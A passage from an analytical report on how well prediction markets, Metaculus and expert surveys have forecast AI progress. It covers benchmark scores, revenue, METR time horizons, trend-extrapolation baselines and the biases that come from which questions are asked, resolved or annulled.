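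When the crowd expected too much, it was often badly wrong. Outcomes below the crowd's median were more likely to fall under its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. Prieto found no common cause for the largest errors in either direction, and none seemed to be caused by a paper published just before the deadline.

The crowd's average log score at closing was 0.701, on a scale where a flat forecast gets 0 and higher is better. Prieto described this as narrowly beating chance. The average for all resolved Metaculus questions about numbers and dates was 2.17. If these are natural logarithms, the crowd typically gave the right answer about twice the probability density that a flat forecast would, compared with nearly nine times for all such questions.

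Mühlbacher thought the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. A forecast made a year before a question resolves will normally score worse than one made a week before. He recommended time-averaged scores instead, although he expected broadly similar results.

His other objection was to the finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat a flat one. That share may be better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat forecast only two-thirds of the time. A flat forecast gives each of the 11 possible totals a 9.1% chance. The perfect forecast gives a higher chance to each total from 5 to 9, and these come up in 24 of the 36 possible rolls. The average log score has the same limitation, because the perfect dice forecast would average only 0.13. A low score can therefore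 reflect an unpredictable question as well as a poor forecaster.

An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, had much better results. Its forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, and their log score averaged 1.766 on 11 questions about numbers and dates. Prieto found no bias on these or on 23 yes-or-no questions. Some of these questions are probably also in Dillon's sample, since both drew on Metaculus' separate AI site, so the two studies shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

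### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey is a more recent test, with forecasts made about a year ahead. It was open to anyone from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part. Its organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, and several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts with their followers.

The respondents weren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers, and they were especially likely to expect fast progress. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of that group had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

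These are the median forecasts for the best scores by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

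RE-Bench measures how much an AI improves a piece of starting code, and a score of 1 means the AI's code performs as well as an expert's solution. Scores on the other benchmarks are the percentage of tasks solved.

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecast was mostly right. This is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld. Epoch AI made its assessment when the best known OSWorld score was 66.3%, and later raised that figure. The benchmark's developers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the scores may not refer to quite the same test.

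The combined median on FrontierMath was close partly because early and late errors cancelled out. The survey was open both before and after the o3 announcement, and according to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low before it and about 10 points too high afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists 138 ranked forecasters from before the announcement and 275 from after it. A different mix of early and late forecasters would have moved the combined median away from 40%, even if each group's forecasts had stayed the same.

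On Cybench, the organisers unwittingly gave respondents an outdated best score of 35%. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, which added to the correct starting score gives 72% and would have halved the error. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

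SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents predicted scores that were clearly too high. Some reasoned that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores usually rise quickly once they begin to climb. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and wasn't sure why scores stopped near 80%, since different models had together solved 87% of the problems. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development, also overestimated progress on the benchmark. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

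Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of those ranges contained it, compared with 70% on Cybench. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found a much larger error among experts on the institute's own panel, which is not an open platform like Metaculus or Manifold. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so scores on new sets may be lower, but the institute said the 2026 answer would be at least 33%. The institute had also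 found that experts and superforecasters in an earlier study underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test.

### Revenue, public concern and risk

Respondents to the 2025 survey made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI put the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained that figure.

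Part of the problem was again an outdated starting figure. The survey materials gave a total of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, faster than even these respondents expected.

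AI 2027 was closer on revenue, perhaps because its forecast came several months later and covered only OpenAI. It predicted $18 billion, and the company reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that OpenAI's market value would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but that happened four months later, in October.

Respondents overestimated public concern. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and less than 0.5% had been naming computers or technological advances. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the share rose to only about 0.6%. Some respondents expected job losses or worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Epoch AI suspected that others had just chosen a small round number, so the error may not reflect a considered view of public opinion.

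The survey also included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% to a higher rating for the ability to act autonomously, and both happened. They gave only 30% to a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which Epoch AI also recorded as a Yes. Many had doubted that AI would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

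Whether the 30% forecast was a mistake depends on how the organisers handled a change in OpenAI's rating system. OpenAI replaced the system in April 2025 and stopped rating persuasion, so the fourth question, which was about persuasion, had no answer. In May, Binksmith and colleagues planned to treat the weapons question as ambiguous too, because OpenAI now measured that risk differently. That would have left the 30% forecast without a score. They later decided to count the question, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.49.

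## Crowd forecasts against simple trend extrapolation

Extending a trend line from past results requires no knowledge of AI, so a crowd forecast that is no more accurate adds little. Nobody seems to have published a study that scores a forecasting platform against trend lines on a set of resolved AI questions, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The best cases are about the length of task that AI models can complete, because researchers publish the trend and traders bet on where it will go next.

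### Four ways to extend a trend

The simplest *trend baseline* predicts no change. The median forecast in the AI 2025 survey beat this baseline on all five benchmarks. On Cybench, respondents missed by 20 points, while the baseline would have missed by 47. On public concern about technology, the baseline would have done better than the crowd. By Epoch AI's figures, it would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by almost 1.4.

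A straight line adds the same amount every month. An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor instead:

Value after time t = latest value × 2^(t ÷ d)

Here d is the doubling time. This formula suits quantities without an obvious ceiling, such as computing power, revenue and task length, but the starting value matters as much as the growth rate. Many respondents to the 2025 survey said they were assuming revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. Tripling the survey's outdated starting figure gives $14.1 billion, and tripling Epoch AI's later estimate gives $19.2 billion. The crowd forecast $16 billion, which is between the two and about half the actual revenue.

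Benchmark scores can't pass 100%, so they need an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling C:

ln(score ÷ (C − score)) = a + b × t

For example, the best score that Binksmith and colleagues accepted on SWE-bench Verified was 62% in December 2024 and 70% in May 2025. Extending those two points gives these forecasts:

| Trend | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 81% | 100% |
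| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 79% | 90% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 90% | 78% | 86% |

The actual score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. All three trends were closer than the survey's 88%, but they use a result from months after the survey closed, so the comparison is unfair to the survey. The shape of the curve made little difference over seven months but makes a large difference over 19 months, when the straight line ends up slightly above the maximum possible score.

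### Giving a trend an error range

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on software tasks, tests the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is much shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

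According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an exponential fitted those data much better than a straight line. METR doesn't use an S-curve because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

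A trend line gives a single number, and the CRPS of a single number is just the size of the miss. To compete with a crowd that states probabilities, the line needs a range around it. One way to find the range is to go back to earlier dates, fit the line to what people knew then, extend it by the same number of months and record each miss. For an exponential trend, it makes sense to measure the misses in doublings, so that forecasting half the true value is as bad as forecasting twice the true value. If the misses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

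CRPS = σ × [z × (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 0.564]

Here z is the actual miss divided by σ, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z.

Few models have measured time horizons, so past forecast errors give only a rough range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes time horizons uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions. We therefore assume that each trend has an 80% range from half to twice its forecast, which gives a standard deviation (σ) of 0.78 doublings.

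We can test trend extrapolation on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, which covered models released by the end of that month. Its description starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every seven months gives 3.2 hours a year later, and doubling every four months gives 7.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The CRPS, a measure of forecast error, is 1.46 doublings for the slower trend and 0.36 for the faster one.

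Traders also expected a horizon of less than 12 hours. At one point they gave a 57% chance that it would be between 6 and 8 hours, and a 13% chance that it would be between 8 and 16. Those prices probably date from before 4 February, when METR added GPT-5.2 at about 6.5 hours, because traders still gave a 25% chance that it would be between 4 and 6 hours.

### The 90-minute question

In mid-December 2025, Manifold traders put a 50% probability on a "publicly known" model achieving an 80% time horizon of 90 minutes by September 2026. The 80% horizon of leading models was then about 27 minutes, so it would have to double about every 5.2 months to reach 90 minutes in nine months.

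The table compares the market with four trends, each with the range described above. METR expects the 50% and 80% horizons to grow at similar rates, so the same doubling times can apply to both. The Brier scores assume the answer is yes.

| Forecast in December 2025 | Median for September 2026 | Chance of at least 90 minutes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27 minutes | 1% | 0.97 |
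| Doubling every 7 months | 66 minutes | 28% | 0.52 |
| Doubling every 165 days | 85 minutes | 46% | 0.29 |
| Manifold's traders | – | 50% | 0.25 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 128 minutes | 74% | 0.07 |

The best 80% horizon reached about 1.5 hours by April 2026, five months before the deadline. If the market resolves by METR's figures, which its title doesn't mention, and 1.5 hours isn't rounded up, the answer was yes. In that case, the traders' forecast was more accurate than the seven-month trend but less accurate than the four-month one. Their price was very close to 51%, the average of the two trends' probabilities, so someone who had no idea which pace would continue could have matched the crowd by weighting them equally.

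The 165-day trend shows why a baseline must use only data available on the forecast date. METR used that doubling time for models since 2023 until January 2026, when it moved to a larger set of tasks. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the change alone cut the doubling time to 131 days and raised Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. An analyst who fitted a "December 2025" trend to the revised data would get 115 minutes instead of 85, and the median would move from just below the threshold to well above it. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives 129 days for the same period, based on a later results file.

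These changes also make the outcome harder to interpret. An increase from 27 to 90 minutes in four months implies a doubling time of about 2.3 months, shorter than in any of the trends in the table. Some of the increase may come from the new tasks and the correction. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting its curve would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

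### The fitting window

The growth rate of an exponential trend depends on which models the forecaster estimates it from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gives seven months. The four-month figure fits the more recent models.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) came out on 29 January, so forecasters had all three of these doubling times on 1 February. The table applies each doubling time from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, starting at a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

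| Source of the forecast | Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours |
| Manifold's traders, 1 February | – | About 20 hours |

The traders' figure comes from Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, where they gave a 53% chance to a horizon of more than 20 hours and 45% to more than 21. Their figure was closest to the extrapolation from the longest window, even though METR had just published much faster recent rates.

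METR's next update came out on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with task length doubling every 3.6 months. If that refers to the 50% horizon, the result so far is about 40 hours. On that figure, the extrapolation from the 2023 window was nearly right, the traders were about one doubling too low, and the extrapolation from the 2024 window was more than one and a half doublings too high. Whether the crowd looks too cautious or sensible therefore depends on the window used for comparison, and an analyst who chooses the window after seeing the result can determine whether the crowd or the trend looks more accurate.

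A fair test would fix the window in advance or average several windows. The forecaster would still have to choose a starting point. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, and if a record lies above the fitted line, a forecast that starts from the record will be higher than one that follows the line.

The description of Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gives the doubling time implied by each range, so traders could see how much the growth rate mattered. A horizon of 16 hours meant a doubling about every 4.5 months since GPT-5. Traders put the chance of a horizon at least that long at 30% in September 2025, 15% in mid-December and 21% in early February.

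The traders' estimate had therefore fallen by half just before METR added Opus 4.5 on 19 December. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons that long. If that model counts as released, the traders' estimates were too low on all three dates. Their median stayed above the 8 hours implied by the seven-month trend, though, so they gave some weight to the faster recent growth.

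### An expert panel and a market

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the 80% horizon in spring 2026, when the longest was about 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours. Measured from mid-April, these forecasts imply a doubling every 7 to 8.5 months, which is about the long-run pace or slightly slower. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated that the 80% horizon doubles much faster, every 4.2 months. At that pace, it would reach about 6 hours by the end of the year.

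Manifold's traders were closer to the faster trend. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* was a market on whether METR would estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. The price was 79% in late March and 86% on 19 April. With the same error range as before, the seven-month trend gives 61% and the 4.2-month trend gives 91%. A panel with a median of 3 to 3.5 hours would put the chance of a yes at a little over half.

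The market's traders also disagreed about which window to extrapolate from. One noted that Anthropic's models had been improving quickly, but that a trend line starting from o3 or GPT-5 would end slightly below three hours.

METR's latest reported time horizon is a working week, but if that is a 50% horizon, it doesn't settle which forecast is closer. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months supports the faster forecast, since at that rate a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to more than 7 hours by the end of December. The panel's forecast looks too low on that evidence, but an 80% horizon measured on the new tasks could differ from either trend for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

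### Good and bad reasons to leave the trend

Some forecasters expected growth to slow because companies couldn't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace, about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024, to increased spending on this method, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. For the same reason, the post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's reported doubling time hadn't shown the slowdown by November, but the argument gave forecasters a reason to doubt an 89-day trend.

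About a dozen staff at METR, which makes the measurements, were roughly as cautious as the traders on Manifold. In an informal poll quoted by one trader, they gave an average chance of 68% that the 50% time horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Traders on Manifold gave 71% and 23%. This makes it less likely that the crowd was cautious because it didn't know the trend, although both groups may have shared a habit of discounting it.

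The evidence of habit is better in the 2025 survey. Epoch AI read several dozen respondents' explanations and found that some who underestimated the Cybench result hadn't extended the existing trend. They said the benchmark seemed hard but didn't explain how that led to their number.

Trend extrapolation also misses sudden jumps. A line fitted to earlier MATH scores would have missed Minerva's result by at least as much as the Hypermind crowd did. A change in the growth rate is harder to recognise than a single jump. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. A trend fitted only to earlier models would have predicted growth that was too slow, but forecasters had little data at the time to show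 this.

Reacting to a jump can cause the opposite error, a forecast that is too high. After o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, Epoch AI's reviewer expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought 75% was reasonable, partly because of simulations based on the few scores available. The result was 40.7%. However, OpenAI had reported the 25% score, while Epoch AI measured the 40.7%, and Epoch AI's own best score for o3 was only 18.7%.

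Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, made a similar revision. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The 40-hour horizon in November suggests that her first forecast was too low and her second too high. Measured in doublings, both forecasts missed by about as much as the extrapolations from the longest and shortest fitting windows.

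She had warned that METR's tasks could barely distinguish between the best models. Only 19 of the software tasks take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of those at least once. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. The lower end is below the trend since 2019 and the upper end is far above the trends from all three windows, so a single measurement couldn't settle which trend was right.

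A trend can also describe its own benchmark accurately and still be a poor baseline for a broader question. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's internal data show the 80% horizon on real research tasks growing far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A crowd that forecasts slower progress on such work than METR's chart implies isn't necessarily ignoring a trend, because the work may follow a different one.

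## Which AI questions get asked, resolved or annulled

A platform's record covers only the questions that someone thought to ask, that a moderator or market creator found workable, and that later got an answer. Each step removes some questions, and the rest can make the crowd look more accurate or more biased than it is.

### Which questions people ask

Metaculus rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work, according to the site's *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Question writers should also check that someone who could see the future could tell for certain whether the event had happened. One example in the guidelines of a question that has trouble passing this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal its creators didn't give it.

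Questions about benchmark scores are easy to resolve because anyone can check the score on a leaderboard. They therefore probably make up a larger share of forecasting questions than of what people want to know about AI. Crowds have often forecast benchmark scores too low, so this shifts the measured bias towards underprediction. The effect on measured accuracy is unknown.

Question writers also choose the thresholds. When FrontierMath came out, the best models solved about 2% of its problems. Manifold users soon opened *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* and *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, between the two thresholds.

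Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster expects an AI model to score about 45% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their expected Brier score is 0.25 on a question about whether the model will score above 45%, 0.13 for 60% and 0.02 for 75%, although they know the same amount about AI in all three cases. A crowd therefore looks more accurate when thresholds are further from the likely result.

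Thresholds far from the likely outcome also make bias harder to detect. If a forecaster's whole probability curve is ten points too low, they give a 37% chance of passing 50% when they should give 63%. For a threshold of 90%, the same mistake changes the probability by less than one percentage point.

Popular subjects often get many questions. At least six Manifold markets depended on the best FrontierMath score of 2025. Polymarket's December 2025 market on Arena's leaderboard with style control had 18 contracts, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*. Seventeen resolved No, and nobody had traded on nine of them. Counting every market or contract separately gives a few events a large influence on the average, which could raise or lower the measured accuracy or bias.

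The choice of subjects also depends on who uses a site. In a letter to investors, Manifold wrote that many of its active users came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If these users ask about what they know best, Manifold's record will overstate how well its crowd would forecast AI questions chosen at random.

### The reissued FrontierMath market

Manifold's first market on the best FrontierMath score of 2025 had five ranges, the highest of which ran from 30% to 100%. Traders eventually gave that range an 89% probability, so the market provided almost no information on whether the score would be 35% or 95%. Manifold opened a new market with higher ranges and planned to do the same whenever AI exceeded expectations. It preferred this to starting with 20 ranges, which would have spread traders' money too thinly.

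The table shows each market's total squared error across the ranges (0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible), measured against the survey's official result of 40.7%.

| Forecast | Range containing the result | Probability given to it | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranges | 30–100% | 89% | 0.02 |
| New ranges, February 2025 | 40–45% | 12% | 1.00 |
| New ranges, late 2025 | 40–45% | 9% | 1.19 |
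| Same chance for each new range | 40–45% | 17% | 0.83 |

The old market looks very accurate because its top range had become so easy to predict. Keeping such markets in a sample makes the crowd look more accurate. Leaving them out hides underprediction, because Manifold reissues a market only after AI has done better than expected, and an analyst who scores only the new version misses that surprise.

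The new version could show forecasts that were too high or too low, depending on the date chosen. In February, the median forecast of Manifold's traders was about 56%, well above the result. Late in the year, they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%, so their median was below 35%, which was too low.

The February prices come from a copy that shows the market as resolved on 12 February, before anyone knew the answer, with 38% for the top range, 21% for the next and so on. Manifold ran two versions of the market, one for mana and one for sweepcash, which users could exchange for real money. Because it was shutting down sweepcash trading, Manifold settled that version at its own market percentages and let the mana version continue.

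The sweepcash version of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* ended the same way on the same day. Manifold told investors that fewer people had used sweepcash than it had hoped, and that sweepcash made the site more confusing.

An automatic scoring program could easily treat these settlements as outcomes. If a market settled at 38%, the program would then record no error for a forecast of 38%, even though nobody could yet answer the question.

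### Questions that resolve early

Suppose a crowd forecasts when 100 events will happen, spreading its probability for each evenly over the next ten years. The crowd is perfectly calibrated, so ten events happen each year. After two years, 20 questions have resolved, all well before the crowd's median of five years. Someone who looked only at those 20 would conclude that the crowd had greatly underestimated the speed of progress.

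| Years since opening | Questions resolved | Share that came before the median | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 4 years early |
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 2.5 years early |
| 8 | 80 | 63% | 1 year early |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | None |

The crowd also looks less accurate than it is when judged on the first questions to resolve. Its average CRPS is 0.25 on the first 20, compared with 0.17 on all 100 (lower is better). The log score avoids this problem here because a flat forecast gets the same log score no matter when the event happens.

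Yes-or-no questions can mislead in the same way. A question about whether AI will do something by 2030 will usually have resolved by 2026 only if the answer is yes. Including it while leaving out similar questions that are still open makes the crowd's probabilities look too low. The Manifold analysis that removed markets lasting less than a week had the opposite problem, since it probably removed mostly markets that resolved yes.

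Analysts can avoid both problems by including every question whose original deadline has passed, however early it resolved. Questions about a number on a fixed date are also safer, because they can be resolved whether the number is high or low. The 69 resolved questions from Open Philanthropy's 111 are therefore less vulnerable to early-resolution bias than a set of questions about when something will happen.

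### Using the questions that are still open

Open questions are evidence as well, because the crowd gave each event some chance of having happened by now. One remedy is to add up those chances and compare the total with the number of events that have happened:

Expected resolutions by today = F₁(today) + F₂(today) + … + Fₙ(today)

Here F₁(today) is the probability the crowd gave to the first event happening by today, and so on for all n questions. In the example, this gives 100 × 0.2 = 20 after two years, which matches the actual number. Dillon's check of all 41 date questions was a rough version of this method. The method can show whether a crowd expected events too soon or too late, but not how well it distinguished early events from late ones.

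Another remedy is to treat open questions as *censored* data. Medical researchers do this when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they know it will be longer than the trial. A forecast can get a log score on the same basis:

Event happened at time t: log score = ln(f(t))

Event hasn't happened by time T: log score = ln(1 − F(T))

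Here f(t) is the height of the forecast curve at t, and 1 − F(T) is the forecast's probability for dates after T. The table compares the calibrated crowd with a rival who wrongly expects every event within four years and spreads probability evenly over that period. The scores are totals after two years, and higher is better.

| Forecast | 20 resolved questions | 80 open questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
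| Calibrated, spread over ten years | −46 | −18 | −64 |
| Too fast, spread over four years | −28 | −55 | −83 |

On the resolved questions alone, the rival wins. Once the open questions count, the calibrated crowd is clearly ahead.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts what the field should work on. One of the highest priorities was how to validate forecasts when some questions remain unresolved. The platforms' accuracy scores discussed earlier still use only resolved questions.

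### Overdue questions and missing results

Both remedies assume that an event hasn't happened if its question is still open, but a question can stay open because nobody has resolved it. After Dillon published his study in 2021, a man who had written many of Metaculus's AI questions told him that he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks. Eighteen months later, he hadn't done so. Dillon's sample had only 64 resolved questions, so another 40 could have changed his results considerably.

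The resolution date on a Metaculus question is a guess, and administrators don't have to follow it. Metaculus's version of the FrontierMath question was due to resolve on 1 January 2026, but a copy of the page from June 2026 still shows an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters. The median was 65.7% when there were 15 forecasters. The later estimate was close to the official figure of 40.7%, but it can't improve the platform's record until someone resolves the question.

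Overdue questions probably have more "no" answers than "yes" answers, because companies announce their successes, but someone has to check that an event didn't happen. If so, leaving these questions out makes the crowd seem to have underestimated progress. It may also make the crowd look less accurate, since many of the missing answers would have been easy to predict.

A question can also resolve on time with an answer that is too low because nobody tested the best model. The official 2025 result on RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. The median forecast of 1.1 would then have been an underestimate. Missing results tend to hide underprediction, but they can make forecasts look either more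 or less accurate than they were.

Manifold's 2026 market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, on the benchmark's hardest problems, partly allows for late test results. If a company releases a model in 2026 but the model is tested after the year ends, the person who resolves the market may still count the score.

### Annulled questions

Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for questions without an answer. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" means that events made one of the question's assumptions false.

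The 2025 survey's question about persuasion couldn't be resolved because OpenAI stopped rating that risk. The median forecast was a 40% chance of a higher rating, which would have earned a Brier score of 0.36 for a yes or 0.16 for a no. In Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, traders bet on 12 statements about the best model at the end of 2025. The creator resolved 11 of them and annulled the statement that the model had more than a trillion parameters, probably because OpenAI hadn't published the number.

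Metaculus also annuls some questions by design. In a *conditional pair*, forecasters might estimate the chance of a new AI law if a serious accident happens and the chance if none does. Only one condition can come true, so Metaculus annuls the question with the other condition.

Annulment probably makes crowds look more accurate. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* says ambiguity is a bigger problem over longer periods, because the world has more time to change in ways the question's writer didn't expect. Annulling ambiguous questions therefore removes a larger share of long-range questions, which tend to be harder to forecast. The effect on measured bias is unknown, because nobody knows how most annulled questions would have resolved.

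Writing questions carefully helps prevent ambiguous resolutions, but *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that many Metaculus questions still resolve ambiguously, even though moderators review them before publication.

### When a benchmark changes

SWE-bench Verified shows how a flawed test can make forecasts look wrong. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

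The audit found faulty tests in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, while the median forecast was 88%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were holding scores near 80%, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. The audit makes that explanation more plausible, so the forecasters' error may have come more from misjudging the test than from misjudging AI.

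But 84% wasn't a strict limit, since models had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which might have helped them pass faulty tests.

One trader in the Manifold market had anticipated this, predicting that the best score would probably exceed 90% if 3% of the problems were faulty and fall short of 90% if 7% were.

FrontierMath had errors too. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it found errors in 42% of all the problems and published a corrected set of 338. Of these, 43 are in Tier 4, the hardest group. Two of the 43 are public, so a model's Tier 4 score normally covers the other 41.

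Correcting a benchmark can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Before the update, a trader in the 2026 market put the best Tier 4 score at 20 out of 48, or 42%. If all 20 solved problems had stayed in the set, the same answers would have scored 49% on the new set of 41. Accepting one more answer that Epoch AI had wrongly rejected would raise the score to 51%, which is in a different range on Manifold.

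Question writers have set different rules for benchmark updates. The 2026 market uses the updated problems if their difficulty is comparable, while Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* uses whichever version is most comparable to the original. Two markets on the same benchmark could therefore resolve differently after a correction like Epoch AI's.

Traders in the 2026 market at one point gave a score of at least 90% only a 4% chance. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected set. If that result meets the market's cost limit, the traders' forecast was far too low, although the easier scoring may explain a small part of the error.

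A model can get two different scores even on an unchanged benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, and a model needs software called a *harness* to work on them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

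ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models. A question about whether any model would reach 80% could resolve either way unless its author had specified the harness. Allowing any harness makes a yes more likely than requiring the standard one, so the crowd's forecasts look lower relative to the outcomes.

### Who settles a dispute

Some platforms drop a disputed question, while others make someone choose an answer:

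| Platform | Who decides | If the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Administrators | They resolve it as ambiguous or annul it |
| Manifold | The market's creator | The creator can annul it or resolve it to a percentage |
| Polymarket | Holders of the UMA token, after repeated disputes | Polymarket may clarify the rules, but the vote decides |
| Kalshi | The company | The company applies the contract's rules |

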